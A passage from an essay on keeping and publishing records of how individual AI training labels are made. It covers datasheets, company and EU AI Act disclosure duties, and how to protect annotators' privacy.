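Records of how a label was made often can't be reconstructed later, but keeping them needn't take much work. The guidelines, prompt and aggregation rule are the same for thousands of cases, so a project can store each version once and refer to it by number. Only the individual labels and changes need separate entries, and most labelling software could save them automatically.

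### What developers disclose and must disclose

Public documentation usually describes a whole dataset or model. In a datasheet, a format that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, a dataset's creators explain how they collected and labelled the data and who did the work. In a data statement, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the same year, they describe the annotators' backgrounds. Either document could show that most of a dataset's annotators were American, but not which of them labelled a particular example.

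Some research datasets go further and release every annotator's answers. The group-by-group tests on DICES-350, the collection of safety ratings, would have been impossible with only majority labels.

AI companies disclose less about their training labels. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the principles that guide their models, so outsiders can criticise the standards but can't trace how a particular label was made. The labelling model in Constitutional AI applied a single principle to each comparison, so even a reader with the full list couldn't tell which principle it had used for a given label.

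In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, university researchers score companies on what they disclose. The average score was about 40 out of 100 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. Training data was one of the areas where companies disclosed least. The index assesses disclosure about a company's model as a whole, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how a given case was labelled.

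The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template for the summary covers broad types of source, such as public datasets, scraped websites and AI-generated data, but doesn't require a history of each label. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for these models, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

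The other duty, data governance, applies to high-risk systems, such as some that employers use to select job applicants. Article 10 of the Act requires providers of these systems to manage how they prepare training data, including annotation and labelling. Providers must also describe their labelling procedures in technical documentation, which is for regulators, not the public. A chatbot that advises the woman about her friend would usually not count as high-risk, so these rules would rarely cover the labels that shaped its advice.

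The data-governance rules are also not yet in force. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, without changing their content. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment more cosmetic than real and argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Critics who share that view would probably oppose a legal duty to document every label.

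None of these company disclosures or legal duties gives the public the history of an individual label. A company could make all the disclosures and meet all the duties, and still be unable to say whether a person, a model or both had decided that the woman did wrong.

### Protecting the annotators

Publishing complete records could expose the people who made the labels. Together, one person's verdicts on a few hundred questions about abortion, religion and sex could amount to a detailed profile of their beliefs. Replacing names with codes only partly protects them, because the code still links all of a person's answers, and a few background details may be enough to identify them.

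In the supervised study, Choi and colleagues obtained consent to release participants' answers but reported their demographic details only as totals. The 31 participants included 11 people from ten countries that each supplied only one or two, so at least nine people were the only participant from their country. If the released data had included nationality beside each answer, anyone who knew that a particular Austrian or Grenadian had taken part could probably have looked up that person's moral opinions.

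Removing background details altogether would prevent outsiders from checking whether the labels misrepresented a particular group. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting relevant characteristics for subjective tasks, but warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive information when doing so is unnecessary or unsafe.

Some fields in the record need more protection than others. A project can publish its guidelines, prompts, model versions and aggregation rules without exposing any annotator. It can usually publish individual labels too, if the annotators consent and the codes that identify them don't carry over from one dataset to another. Written rationales need checking first, since someone might explain a verdict by describing their own divorce. The project can keep annotators' background details private, let an independent auditor use them to compare groups, and publish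 results only for groups large enough that no one can be identified.
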